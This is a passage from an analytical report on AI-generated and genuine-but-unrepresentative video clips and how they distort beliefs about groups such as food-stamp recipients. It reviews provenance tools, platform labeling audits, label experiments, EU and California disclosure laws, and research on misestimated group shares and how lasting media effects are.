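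Whether a fact-check does more good than harm also depends on who reads it. Suppose it lowers the estimate of a reader who has seen the clip by three points and raises the estimate of one who hasn't by one point. It then improves the average estimate only if more than a quarter of its readers had already seen the clip. That is plausible for a clip with 1.7 million views but unlikely for one with 900. Putting the rate in the headline and leaving out the still of the woman might reduce the harm to new readers, though nobody seems to have tested this on beliefs about a group.

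### Rates that are unknown or unwelcome

Correcting a belief about how common a behavior is requires a figure for its actual frequency, and no such figure exists for many of the behaviors shown in fabricated clips. There are no official statistics on how many recipients shout at cashiers, for example. Even where figures exist, they may not reflect well on the group. In France in 2015, 18.1% of immigrants in the labor force were unemployed, against 9.1% of everyone else. Guriev and his colleagues included these rates among the official figures in their study, and a reader could fairly conclude from them that immigrants were twice as likely to be unemployed.

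But before reading anything, 63% of participants overestimated the unemployment rate among immigrants, and 39% put it above 30%. Only about 10% underestimated it. The unwelcome figure was therefore better than most participants had expected. For the 10%, an accurate correction should make unemployment among immigrants seem more common than they had supposed.

The same could happen with food stamps. If a survey found that 16% of recipients sell some of their benefits, a fact-checker who reported it would lower Ben's estimate from 50% but raise that of anyone who had guessed 5%. A fact-checker who reports rates only when they are flattering is choosing cases to fit a conclusion, as the clips' producers do, and will eventually be caught. When an unwelcome rate has an obvious comparison, it helps to give the comparison too. Grigorieff and his colleagues told people the unemployment and imprisonment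 rates of US-born citizens before asking about immigrants, so that participants had a reference point for their guesses.

The official estimate covers dollars and not people, so it doesn't strictly rule out Ben's belief that half of all recipients sell their benefits, but it does limit how much they could be selling. If half of them together sold 1.6% of all benefits, the average seller would be selling 3.2% of what he gets, or about $11 a month from the average household's $341. The auditors' upper limit, which is nearly five times the official estimate, would make it about $50. Ben could be right about the 50% only if he is thinking of people who sell a bag of groceries' worth of benefits a month, and not of a woman who sells $2,000.

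## What provenance tools can and cannot tell a viewer

For each clip, someone who knows the official figures has to write a new fact-check like the longer version above. Platforms and lawmakers have put more effort into marking files, which software can do automatically. A **provenance tool** records or reveals where a file came from. An **AI label** is a notice to viewers that someone used AI to make or alter the content. The Atlanta clip had a visible watermark, and many viewers missed or ignored it. Better tools might fix that, so it matters what viewers would learn from tools that worked perfectly.

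### How a file carries its origin

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. When an image generator creates a file, it writes a short record of which program made the file and what edits followed. It then calculates a hash, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds it to the record. It signs the record with the company's secret key. Anyone's software can then check the signature with the company's public key and recalculate the hash to confirm that the record belongs to this picture. A camera can sign a photograph in the same way, so the standard can help to identify genuine pictures as well as AI-generated ones.

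The provenance record is stored in the file alongside the picture and is easy to lose. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) points out that a screenshot removes it and that platforms that don't support the standard may strip it out. A missing record isn't evidence that a file is real or fake, because most genuine files never had one.

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Google's SynthID, for example, makes pixel changes that are too small to see but form a pattern Google's detector can recognize. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) notes that manipulating an image can defeat detection. A detector also finds only the patterns it was built to find. If a generator adds no watermark, the detector will find no watermark in its clips, just as it finds none in camera footage.

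Most viewers never run either check. They see only an AI label, which a platform may add because the uploader declared the use of AI, because the platform's own AI tool made the clip, or because its software found metadata or a watermark. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested how often this works. In September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the 17 files contained signals that software could read. A day later, the platforms had labeled 36 of the 59 uploads:

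| Platform | Uploads that received an AI label |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |

TikTok labeled neither of the files made with OpenAI's tools, although both contained signed C2PA metadata. The maker of the Atlanta clip also used an OpenAI tool and posted it on TikTok. Instagram and YouTube put some of their labels only in the post's description, where viewers have to click once or twice to find them.

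More signals were lost when the researchers downloaded their posts. Most of the original ones were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could read. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own label to the downloaded file. When someone saves a labeled clip from one of the other platforms and posts it elsewhere, the label is usually lost.

In the same audit, the researchers also collected 10,722 existing user posts with search words such as "flood," "war" and "trump," and checked a random 500 by eye. Of the deepfakes they identified, 33% had a platform-applied label, and the median deepfake had 160,000 views. They counted a post as fabricated only when it showed clear signs of fabrication, so these figures leave out the most convincing fakes.

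### Genuine or fabricated, typical or atypical

Engineers may well solve many of these problems. But a signature, a watermark and a label all answer one question, which is where the file came from. LeeYouk makes a similar point about C2PA, whose signed records let people verify a file's origin without establishing that its content is accurate. Whether the content is typical is a separate question again, as four clips about food stamps show:

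| | Typical of recipients | Not typical of recipients |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine** | Phone footage of a mother paying for groceries with her benefits | Phone footage of a man selling $2,000 of benefits for cash |
| **Fabricated** | An AI-made video of a mother paying for groceries with her benefits | The Atlanta interview |

Perfect tools would pass both clips in the top row and flag both in the bottom row. They would pass the man selling his benefits because his clip is unaltered phone footage. They would flag the AI-made mother, although she gives a fairer idea of recipients than he does. Someone who wants to know what recipients are like needs to know which column a clip belongs in, and the tools can't determine that.

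Genuine but atypical material can do a lot of damage. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, measured in experiments how stories about COVID-19 vaccines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They combined the results with view counts to predict the effect of about 13,000 links that circulated on Facebook in the United States in early 2021. They estimated that stories fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

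A flagged story did more harm to each person who saw it, but few people saw one. The most viewed link, a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, had about 55 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. The death and the official investigation mentioned in the headline were both real. A provenance check would have confirmed that the article came from a respected newspaper.

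The 46-fold difference is a prediction based on survey answers, not a count of people who stayed unvaccinated. The unflagged stories include some that fact-checkers never reviewed, so not all of them were accurate. The researchers also measured intentions, and a reader may have put off vaccination because the story frightened her, without thinking that such deaths were common. But a reader who did think so made the same mistake as a viewer who generalizes from a real seller.

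Even perfect labels might do little for a viewer who treats clips as typical of a group. Suppose Anna's initial belief is equivalent to having seen two sellers among 40 food stamp recipients. She then watches 100 clips of recipients selling food stamps, half of them genuine and half fabricated. Because she can't tell which are which, she counts each clip as half a seller, which adds 50 to both numbers and gives her 52 sellers among 90 recipients, or 58%. If the platform then introduces perfect labels, she discards the 50 fakes and counts the 50 genuine clips in full, which again gives her 52 among 90. Her estimate for the group stays the same even though she now judges every clip correctly.

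If she had believed all 100 clips at first, the labels would have helped somewhat, lowering her estimate from 73% (102/140) to 58%. But it should have stayed at 5%, because people had picked every clip for showing a seller.

A more detailed record could sometimes reveal that choice. *Unspectacular Feed* is a prototype in which creators can disclose the prompts, source images and purpose behind an AI-made picture. If viewers could read the request behind the Atlanta clip, they would see that its maker had chosen the trait in advance. LeeYouk tested the system with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using pictures related to the conflict between the United States and Iran. Viewers consulted the disclosures, but thinking well of a disclosure didn't consistently make them trust what the picture showed.

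A candid creator can still invent a misleading scene. Creators may want to keep their prompts private, and one creator interviewed in LeeYouk regarded them as proprietary. Genuine footage has no prompt to disclose. The signed record of a phone video can include the time of recording, but not how many other recipients the phone's owner walked past before finding one worth filming.

### What labels do to belief

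Labels make people more skeptical of fabricated events. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claims.

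Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The wording made some difference. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 and a "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.34.

The plain label hardly changed what people intended to do with the post. It lowered their stated willingness to share by 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations in the two experiments, differences small enough to be due to chance. This fits people like Ben, who share a clip they know is fake. But participants saw a single post and only reported what they would do with it, and some said they hadn't noticed the label at first.

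Disclosing who wrote an argument may make no difference to how persuasive it is. Isabel Gallegos and her colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a short text about a policy, such as paying college athletes, and told them that an AI model had written it, that a human expert had, or nothing about the author. The texts moved support for the policy by 9.74 percentage points on average, according to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026). The labels did not significantly change this effect, although 92% of participants believed them.

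Those participants weren't necessarily being careless, since the quality of an argument, like the AI schoolboys', doesn't depend on who makes it. The Atlanta woman instead claims to have done something, and if she doesn't exist, she can't have done it. A label ought to matter much more for testimony than for arguments, and it did in the deepfake experiments, where warnings removed part of the effect of a confession. But if a viewer treats the clip as an argument about food stamps, the label doesn't change the argument.

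### What people conclude about everything else

A label on one clip also affects how people judge the clips around it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts. Each post paired an AI-generated or human-made image with a true or false claim in the caption, and there were six posts of each combination. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong. Everyone judged whether each claim was true.

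Participants rejected false claims with AI-generated images slightly more often when the image had a label (84.9% versus 82.1%). But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims that came with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made ones. Overall, the groups with labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than the group without, though labels that inform people should have made them better.

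According to the researchers, people used the label as a shortcut, taking "AI" to mean false and no label to mean true. This happened even in the group that saw some wrong labels. The study's four kinds of post resemble the four food-stamp clips above, but they varied in the origin of the picture and the truth of a particular claim. Participants did not judge how common anything was.

The extra trust in unlabeled posts resembles the **implied truth effect** in research on fact-checking. Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false stories make people trust stories without a warning more, because they assume those stories have passed a check. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that AI labels could similarly make unlabeled fakes look authentic. Platforms labeled about a third of the deepfakes in the audit, so this could apply to many fakes.

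Better detection would remove the unlabeled fakes, but genuine clips of rare behavior would still gain credibility from the labels on other clips. That extra trust is justified when a viewer is deciding whether the man with $2,000 of benefits really sold them, because he did. It becomes a problem if she also treats the clip as stronger evidence of how recipients typically behave, as Anna did when she began to count genuine clips in full. None of these experiments tested whether viewers do that.

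Labels make some readers doubt true claims, which is a problem for people who use AI images to illustrate them. A charity that uses an AI-made picture of a family at a food bank, to avoid exposing a real one, can expect a label to make some readers doubt that families go to food banks. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether or not they had to disclose it. Someone who posts genuine footage of the most outrageous recipient he can find avoids both problems.

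Without labels, people have to judge by looking, and they are poor at it. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people without professional experience of AI or video to sort 36 silent clips into real and AI-generated. Participants recognized real footage 64% of the time, but only about 48% of the time when it showed nature. They identified only 43% of the clips generated from a text prompt, the method used for the Atlanta video.

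The researchers conclude that people tend to assume videos are synthetic. Their averages don't quite support this, because participants called 64% of the real clips and about 43% of the AI clips real, so they answered "real" slightly more than half the time. The errors on real clips still matter, because a viewer who has heard that the internet is full of fake food-stamp videos may dismiss a real interview with a recipient who works two jobs, especially if it doesn't fit his picture of the group.

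Even viewers who know that everything on a platform is AI-generated can forget it. Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, analyzed 254 comments on Sora videos, and some commenters reported losing track of what they were watching, with one writing, "Forgot this was AI for a second." If people can forget this while using an app that shows only AI videos, they are unlikely to remember a small label in a mixed feed for months.

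### What the tools are good for

People who build or defend these tools can fairly reply that they never promised to measure how common anything is. Belief in a single fabricated event can also do harm. Someone who thinks that a politician took a bribe, or that a bank's director is on the phone asking for a transfer, needs to know whether the recording is genuine, not what is typical of politicians or directors. Labels reduced belief in false claims in every experiment described here that tested them on fabricated pictures. A label would be enough for Dan, who believed the Atlanta woman had really cheated but thought such cheating was rare.

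Signatures can also help defend genuine footage. Someone embarrassed by a real video can now claim that it "looks like AI," an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. A camera's signature gives a journalist evidence against that claim. It would also help a real recipient whose account of her working day attracts comments calling her a bot.

The benefit of provenance marks most relevant to beliefs about groups is that they make fakes easier to count and trace. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2026) argues that machine-readable marks can help large platforms detect AI-generated content and limit the spread of disinformation. Duke could trace the Atlanta interview to its source partly because the original post named AI in its description. If marks survived copying, researchers could trace thousands of clips at once, identify the accounts that produced them,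 and work out what share of the food-stamp videos in people's feeds were AI-generated.

Such a share would be worth publishing. A viewer who says he sees these people everywhere may be counting forty fakes from three accounts as forty recipients. The figure would correct his idea of where his sample came from, which a fact-check of one clip can't do. It would not reduce his count of genuine sellers, though, and it can be calculated reliably only if enough provenance marks survive. The present audit suggests that too many disappear.

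### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, makes some of this marking compulsory. Companies that provide generative AI must add machine-readable marks to its output. People and organizations that use AI professionally must tell viewers when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. For systems already on the market in August, the duty to mark began on December 2, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

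Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. As of November 18, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The law covers invented people. Its definition of a deepfake refers to content that resembles "existing" persons or events, which could have excluded the Atlanta woman, but under the Commission's guidelines it is enough that a simulated person "can plausibly exist." A professional who published her interview in the EU would therefore have to disclose that AI had made it. An amateur would not, because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal and non-professional purposes. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this exemption could apply to a large share of social media users.

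A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, such as harm to civic discourse. It lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one measure they could take, but doesn't make it compulsory.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool for detecting their own AI content. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, they must also let users add a visible notice to that content, and must put a hidden notice in every image, video or audio file their systems generate. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed these duties from January to August 2026. It also adds duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

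Neither Article 50 nor the California act requires any disclosure about whether what a clip shows is typical. California's hidden notice must give the provider, the AI system and its version, the time the system made the file, and a unique identifier, all of which describe the file's origin. The European definition refers to content that would falsely appear "authentic or truthful," and one could argue that a clip is untruthful if it presents a rare act as normal. But the Commission explains truthfulness as factual correctness. Even if a court accepted the argument, the maker would only have to disclose that the clip was artificial, which Ben already knows.

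The Digital Services Act comes closest to addressing false impressions of what is typical. A platform that the Act requires to examine how its design affects civic discourse could check whether the clips it recommends, genuine or fake, give people a distorted idea of some group. Rijsbosch and colleagues describe no guidance directing platforms to do this.

Lawmakers had good reasons to address only a clip's origin. A program can check a signature, but judging whether a clip is typical requires knowing how common the behavior is, and for many behaviors no such figure exists. A rule against unrepresentative clips would also have to cover genuine footage, and newspapers report much of their news because it is unusual. Someone would have to decide what is normal for each group. For food stamps, that might well be the Department of Agriculture, which publishes the best figures on the program but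 whose secretary was calling it "extremely corrupt" in the weeks when the clips spread.

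## How large and how lasting the effect on a population is

A rule against unrepresentative clips would be worth its difficulties only if such clips change what a large part of the public believes. Most of the experiments described so far can't show whether they do, because they showed a picture, story or video to people who had agreed to look at it, and usually asked for a judgment soon afterwards. Under those conditions, messages with exemplars had an average advantage of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

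Even on generous assumptions, one clip can have little effect on a whole country's average beliefs. Suppose that each of the Atlanta clip's 1.7 million views came from a different American adult, and that each viewer's estimate of how many recipients sell their benefits rose from 5% to 20%. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so the national average would rise by 1.7/260 × 15, or about 0.1 percentage points. An ordinary survey could not detect a change that small. To shift the average noticeably, clips would have to reach far more people or reach the same people repeatedly.

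### Thirty copies of one report

In August 2025, President Trump sent federal agents and the National Guard into Washington, DC, and officers began clearing homeless encampments. AI-made videos of the clearances soon appeared on TikTok. Ramirez Uribe (2025) checked two of them for PolitiFact in *As police clear DC homeless encampments, AI videos distort reality*. One carried the watermark of Veo, Google's video generator, and the other had a label from its creator. In the second video, the trees were bare, although it was the middle of summer.

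Officers really were clearing camps, so the fakes were right about that, but they misled people about the camps' scale. 404 Media's *Real Footage Combined With AI Slop About DC* describes two short clips that exaggerated the size and disorder of the camps, one with almost a million views and the other with almost half a million. In one of them, tents cover an entire area that resembles the National Mall. The PolitiFact article rates the videos it checked as false but doesn't report how many people were living in tents, so a reader could accept all of it and still picture thousands of people living in them.

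Many of the clips were also copies of one another. Accounts took the voiceover from a popular creator's video, which used real footage, and laid it over AI footage. One copy, which mixed real and fake scenes, had nearly 200,000 views. 404 Media found at least thirty more with roughly 2,000 to 5,000 views each. Someone who saw five of these would have heard the same report five times over different footage.

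A more uniform set of fakes spread during the spring 2026 war with Iran. They showed American soldiers, often young women in snow or smoke, crying and speaking to their parents ("Mom, Dad, checking in"). Tuquero (2026), in *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, reports that PolitiFact found at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted such videos, which together had 29.6 million views. Each account usually reused one type of background and script with a new face. Some videos had AI labels, but even commenters on those didn't seem to realize the soldiers were fake. The platforms removed the accounts after PolitiFact asked about them.

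Someone who sees the same clip twenty times knows it is one clip. Twenty clips with twenty faces look like twenty people. Ten fakes were enough to take Ben from 50% to 60% in the earlier calculation, and he had a firm opinion to begin with. If Carla, with her two sellers among forty recipients, watches twenty AI-made confessions and counts each as a separate recipient, her estimate rises from 5% to 22/60, or 37%. If she notices that they all follow one script and counts them as a single case, it rises only to 3/41, or 7.3%. (As before, a fabricated clip should not raise it at all.)

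PolitiFact advises people to open the account behind a suspicious video and check whether it keeps posting videos of different people saying the same thing. This works because the template is obvious when the videos are side by side. A feed spaces them out among other posts, so each one looks like news about another person.

No one seems to have measured what viewers of either set came to believe, and the effect of 29.6 million views could vary greatly with how many people watched. Suppose food-stamp clips drew that many views from people who all started where Carla did. If each view came from a different person, each viewer's estimate of the share of recipients who sell their benefits would rise from 5% to 7.3%, and the national average would rise by about 0.26 points. If the views came from 296,000 people who watched a hundred clips each, the national average would rise by only 0.08 points,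 but those people would believe that 73% of recipients sell their benefits. They would make up about one adult in 900, so a national poll of a thousand people would probably include only about one of them.

### Thirty years of news pictures

The best evidence that pictures might shape a whole public's estimate of how common something is comes from long before AI. In *Race and Poverty in America*, Gilens (1996) recorded the race of each poor person pictured in every story on poverty in *Time*, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News & World Report* from 1988 to 1992. Of the 560 people whose race he could determine, 62% were Black. In fifty randomly chosen stories from the television networks' evening news, the share was 65%. According to the census, 29% of poor Americans were Black. When a 1991 survey asked Americans what percentage of the poor were Black, the median answer was 50%.

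The magazines also made the poor look idle. Among the working-age poor people they pictured, 15% had a job, compared with 51% in reality. The distortion was greater for Black people, 12% of whom were shown with a job when 42% had one, than for other poor people, for whom the figures were 27% and 54%. Nearly all of these pictures were genuine photographs, so a provenance tool would have passed them.

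Gilens acknowledges that he had no data directly showing that the pictures caused the public's error. He offers two kinds of indirect evidence, the first of which concerns where people live. In Michigan and Pennsylvania, where 31% of the poor were Black, residents thought that 50% of the country's poor were Black. In a group of six states including Idaho and the Dakotas, where 1% of the poor were Black, residents put the national figure at 47%. People were evidently not generalizing from the poor people around them, and national news was one thing residents of all these states had in common.

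Beliefs and magazine pictures also changed in the same direction over time. Between 1985 and 1991, the median estimate of the share of poor people who are Black rose from 39% to 50%, while the share of Black people in the magazines' pictures of the poor rose from 50% to 63%. Between 1982 and 1994, the share of people who thought that most of the poor were Black fell from 63% to 55%, and the magazines' share fell from 34% to 26%. The true share hardly changed in those years. But even if beliefs and pictures were unrelated, both comparisons would match in direction one time in four. The magazine figures cover only the six months before each survey, and Gilens calls the 34% and 26% anomalous because the average since 1965 was 54%.

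### Pictures of people at work

Image searches allow a stricter test, because researchers can change the results and measure the effect. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, by Kay, Matuszek and Munson, compared Google's top hundred pictures for 45 occupations with official employment figures. The pictures were fairly accurate overall. If half of the workers in an occupation were women, about 45% of the pictures would show women. Some occupations were much further off. Women made up 27% of American chief executives but 11% of the pictures, according to the University of Washington's account of the study (Langston, 2015).

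Kay and his colleagues then showed people manipulated search results. Participants' estimates of the share of women in each occupation were already quite accurate, and the manipulated results shifted them by about 7% on average. Unlike most studies of exemplars, this one directly measured what people think the base rate is. The shift was modest, and it came from an immediate exposure on a subject people already knew something about.

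*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger study, with more than a million pictures. It placed occupations on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). Across 685 occupations, the census figures averaged 0.08, or about 54% men, and Google's pictures averaged 0.15, or about 57.5%. News text averaged 0, about as far below the census figure as the pictures were above it, though the measure for text is indirect and depends on which words occur together.

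They also ran an experiment, completed by 423 Americans, in which some people searched Google Images for occupations and others searched Google News for written descriptions of them. After each search, participants said which gender they associated with the occupation. Those who searched for pictures ended up with stronger gender associations. An association is a belief about what is characteristic of a group, and someone can strongly associate an occupation with one gender without being wrong about how many men and women work in it.

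Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched for the word "person" in the local language in 37 countries. Where men and women were less equal, the results showed a larger share of men, and seeing skewed results affected what people thought and did. Pictures may therefore pass on an existing inequality to viewers, which would make it hard to tell whether the belief or the picture came first.

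None of these studies used synthetic pictures. The closest evidence on AI images is the experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, in which seeing six uniform faces changed the percentages people gave. The effect was in the same direction, but those participants also answered immediately.

### Wrong estimates that need no media

Gilens looks to causes such as the news to explain the gap between 29% and 50%, but the gap may need much less explanation, because people overestimate small groups of almost every kind and underestimate large ones. In 2022, YouGov found that Americans on average thought 30% of adults were gay or lesbian, when the true figure was about 3%. In a 2025 YouGov survey of 3,906 people that also included gun owners, pet owners and car owners, the same pattern appeared for all but one of the five groups.

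Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition*, analyzed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and concluded that much of the error has nothing to do with the group in question. People make the same mistakes about how many Americans own a washing machine or have a valid passport. According to this account, a person who is unsure of a share moves her answer toward what shares are usually like, which is a sensible thing to do with poor information. A simple version of the idea works with odds, meaning a share divided by the remainder (a share of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25):

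estimated odds = (true odds)^*w* × (typical odds)^(1−*w*)

Here *w* is the weight a person gives to what she knows about this particular group. If the typical share is 50%, its odds are 1 and the second term drops out. Setting *w* to one quarter gives answers close to the 2022 averages:

| Share of American adults who are | True share | Average estimate | Formula with *w* = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
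| Transgender | 0.6% | 21% | 22% |
| Gay or lesbian | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| Bisexual | 4% | 29% | 31% |

A weight of one quarter fits these three groups, so the table illustrates the account but doesn't test it. But the same weight turns the census figure of 29% into an estimate of 44%, so most of the gap between that figure and the 50% that Americans gave in 1991 could have arisen even if every magazine had pictured the poor accurately. With a weight of one half, the formula gives 39%, which is what people said in 1985.

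Likewise, if 2% of food stamp recipients sold their benefits and people had a roughly correct but uncertain idea of this, the formula with a weight of one quarter predicts an average answer of 27%. A journalist who found that figure in a poll would very likely blame the clips. To show that the clips had an effect, a researcher would have to find a difference between people who had seen them and similar people who hadn't. That difference might look small, because if a person's underlying idea of the share doubled from 2% to 4%, her answer would rise only from 27% to 31%.

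Someone who says 27% because she is unsure doesn't hold a mistaken belief that the true figure could correct. That may be partly why telling Americans how many immigrants there are changed their estimates but left their attitudes much the same.

But the account can't explain everything in Gilens' data. Moving an answer toward 50% should never carry it past 50%, yet in 1994, 55% of people said that more of the poor were Black than white, and only 24% said the opposite. Uncertainty alone should produce mistakes in both directions. The account also doesn't explain why the median answer rose by eleven points in six years while the true share stayed the same, unless people became less sure of their answers.

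Kardosh and Sklar (2026) make a similar objection in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, using experiments in which people saw sets of faces and estimated the shares of Black and white faces. When 45% of the faces were Black, the average estimate was above 50%. People overestimated a 25% share of Black faces by much more than a 25% share of white faces. Kardosh and Sklar think that members of minorities stand out and so take up more room in memory. This explanation draws on *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, an earlier series of twelve experiments with 942 participants. They conclude that both mechanisms probably contribute.

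If they are right, a viewer can overcount the Black women in the food-stamp clips even when the clips show them in their true proportion. But their participants estimated the makeup of a group of faces they had just seen. Someone asked about forty million recipients must first decide whether the faces on her phone are a sample of them.

### Weak correlations

Communication researchers have compared heavy and light television viewers since the 1970s, in work called **cultivation research**. Its central claim is that people who watch more television think the real world is more like the one on the screen. The best-known example is the "mean world effect" that Abdallah and Jöckel describe, in which heavy viewing is linked to a belief in a violent world. This is the same link that Shrum and his colleagues could remove with a reminder.

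The correlations are small, averaging about 0.11 for television. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023) combined 66 samples in *Cultivation and social media* and found an average correlation of 0.123 between social media use and people's attitudes and beliefs. If half of the public holds a belief and half uses social media heavily, a correlation of that size means about 56% of heavy users hold the belief, compared with 44% of other people.

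Twelve points would matter a great deal in politics if social media caused them, but here too people choose what they watch. Hermann and colleagues found higher correlations for exposure to specific types of content than for overall use. We would expect this if the content caused the belief, but also if people who already held the belief sought the content out.

The correlations could also understate the influence, because comparing heavy and light viewers detects only the part that differs between them. If nearly everyone saw similar images of the poor on the evening news, everyone's estimate could have risen together, and the correlation between viewing and belief would be close to zero. The near-identical answers from Michigan and Idaho fit that possibility, but they fit the rescaling account equally well. Personalized feeds should make such an influence easier to find, because some people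 now see hundreds of clips on a subject while their neighbors see none.

Even the social media studies appeared too early for us to learn much from them about realistic AI video. One reason to expect a larger effect from such video is that moving pictures of a person are more convincing than a rumor. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment in which Gillian Murphy and her colleagues tested this on 443 people in Ireland. They asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the best deepfakes he could of false stories about two politicians, then showed these to some participants and gave others the same stories as text.

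The deepfakes produced more false memories than text did. Of the people who read a false story, 6% said they remembered the event, compared with 14% for audio or video and 25% for a version that the student had made with a paid service. The deepfakes were not consistently better at changing opinions. The paid version made people 23% less willing to vote for the politician Simon Harris, while an audio recording alone made them 31% less willing. No version affected voting intentions for another politician, Mary Lou McDonald.

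This evidence is about named politicians, and a text can't imitate a passer-by as well as it can report a scandal. But if the result carries over to groups, AI video would add less than it seems to. People could always write thirty made-up anecdotes about welfare cheats and post them from thirty accounts. AI video lets them give each anecdote a face and a voice at almost no cost. Murphy's participants saw only one or two fakes each, so the study didn't test the effect of seeing many.

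### What is left after a month

The damage from a single exposure seems to fade quickly. Most of the harm that the fake speeches did to Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma was gone within a week. But *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020), a meta-analysis, seems to contradict this. It combined 14 experiments that tested people immediately after one story and again between one day and six months later. Stories had an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later.

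That advantage is measured against a message without a story, such as a brochure, rather than against no message, so it can last even as the story's own effect fades. Suppose a story changes attitudes by 0.40 and a brochure changes them by 0.26. If these effects later fall to 0.20 and 0.06, the story has lost half its effect, but the gap is still 0.14. Oschatz and Marker favor an explanation of this kind, in which newer messages weaken both effects. But the gap would stay the same only if both effects fell by the same amount. If both fell by half, it would shrink to 0.07.

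Their own figures suggest that the advantage does shrink. When they compared shorter and longer delays, it fell by 0.002 for each unit of time, which they describe as close to zero. But they recorded time in days, so this appears to mean a fall of 0.06 a month. At that rate, an advantage of 0.16 would disappear in less than three months.

In the meta-analysis, stories had no reliable advantage in changing beliefs, either immediately (0.02) or later (0.11, with a range of uncertainty from −0.11 to 0.34). All but two of the studies concerned health, and none of the effects involved judging how common something is in a group. The study of failing farms did measure such judgments, and readers of the one-sided report were still furthest from the truth after a week or two. An estimate of how common something is may therefore last longer than an opinion of a politician.

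### What repetition could change

A short-lived effect can still matter if something keeps renewing it. Suppose one clip raises a viewer's estimate by one point and 80% of the rise is gone a week later. If she sees one such clip a week, her estimate will settle at about 1.25 points above its old level just after each clip. If she sees one a day, it will settle at about 4.9 points above, because less of the effect fades between clips, even though each clip is equally persuasive. A week after the clips stop, her estimate will be within a point of its old level.

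Cheap generation therefore matters most because it lets makers keep supplying new clips. Eleven accounts could fill feeds with clips of crying soldiers for as long as the war and the advertising money lasted. This arithmetic implies that the effect of the food-stamp clips rose while the shutdown put the program in the news and fell once the makers moved on to another subject.

The calculation could overestimate or underestimate the effect. It assumes that the fiftieth clip influences a viewer as much as the first, but a viewer who counts each clip as a case should be influenced less each time. It also assumes that she forgets each clip at the same rate, but repetition may slow forgetting, as reminders did for fact-checks. Showing different faces may also increase the effect, if viewers tire of one clip sooner than they tire of a type.

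Experiments on synthetic media have not tested any of this, since even the longest followed people for only days or weeks after a few exposures. The evidence on years of repetition comes from television and news photographs, where researchers could observe what people had seen but not assign it. A trial could add a few clips a week to some participants' feeds for several months, vary whether the clips share a template, and keep asking for estimates after the clips stop. It would need participants who agree to see fabricated clips about a real group, and a plan for undoing any beliefs the clips leave behind.
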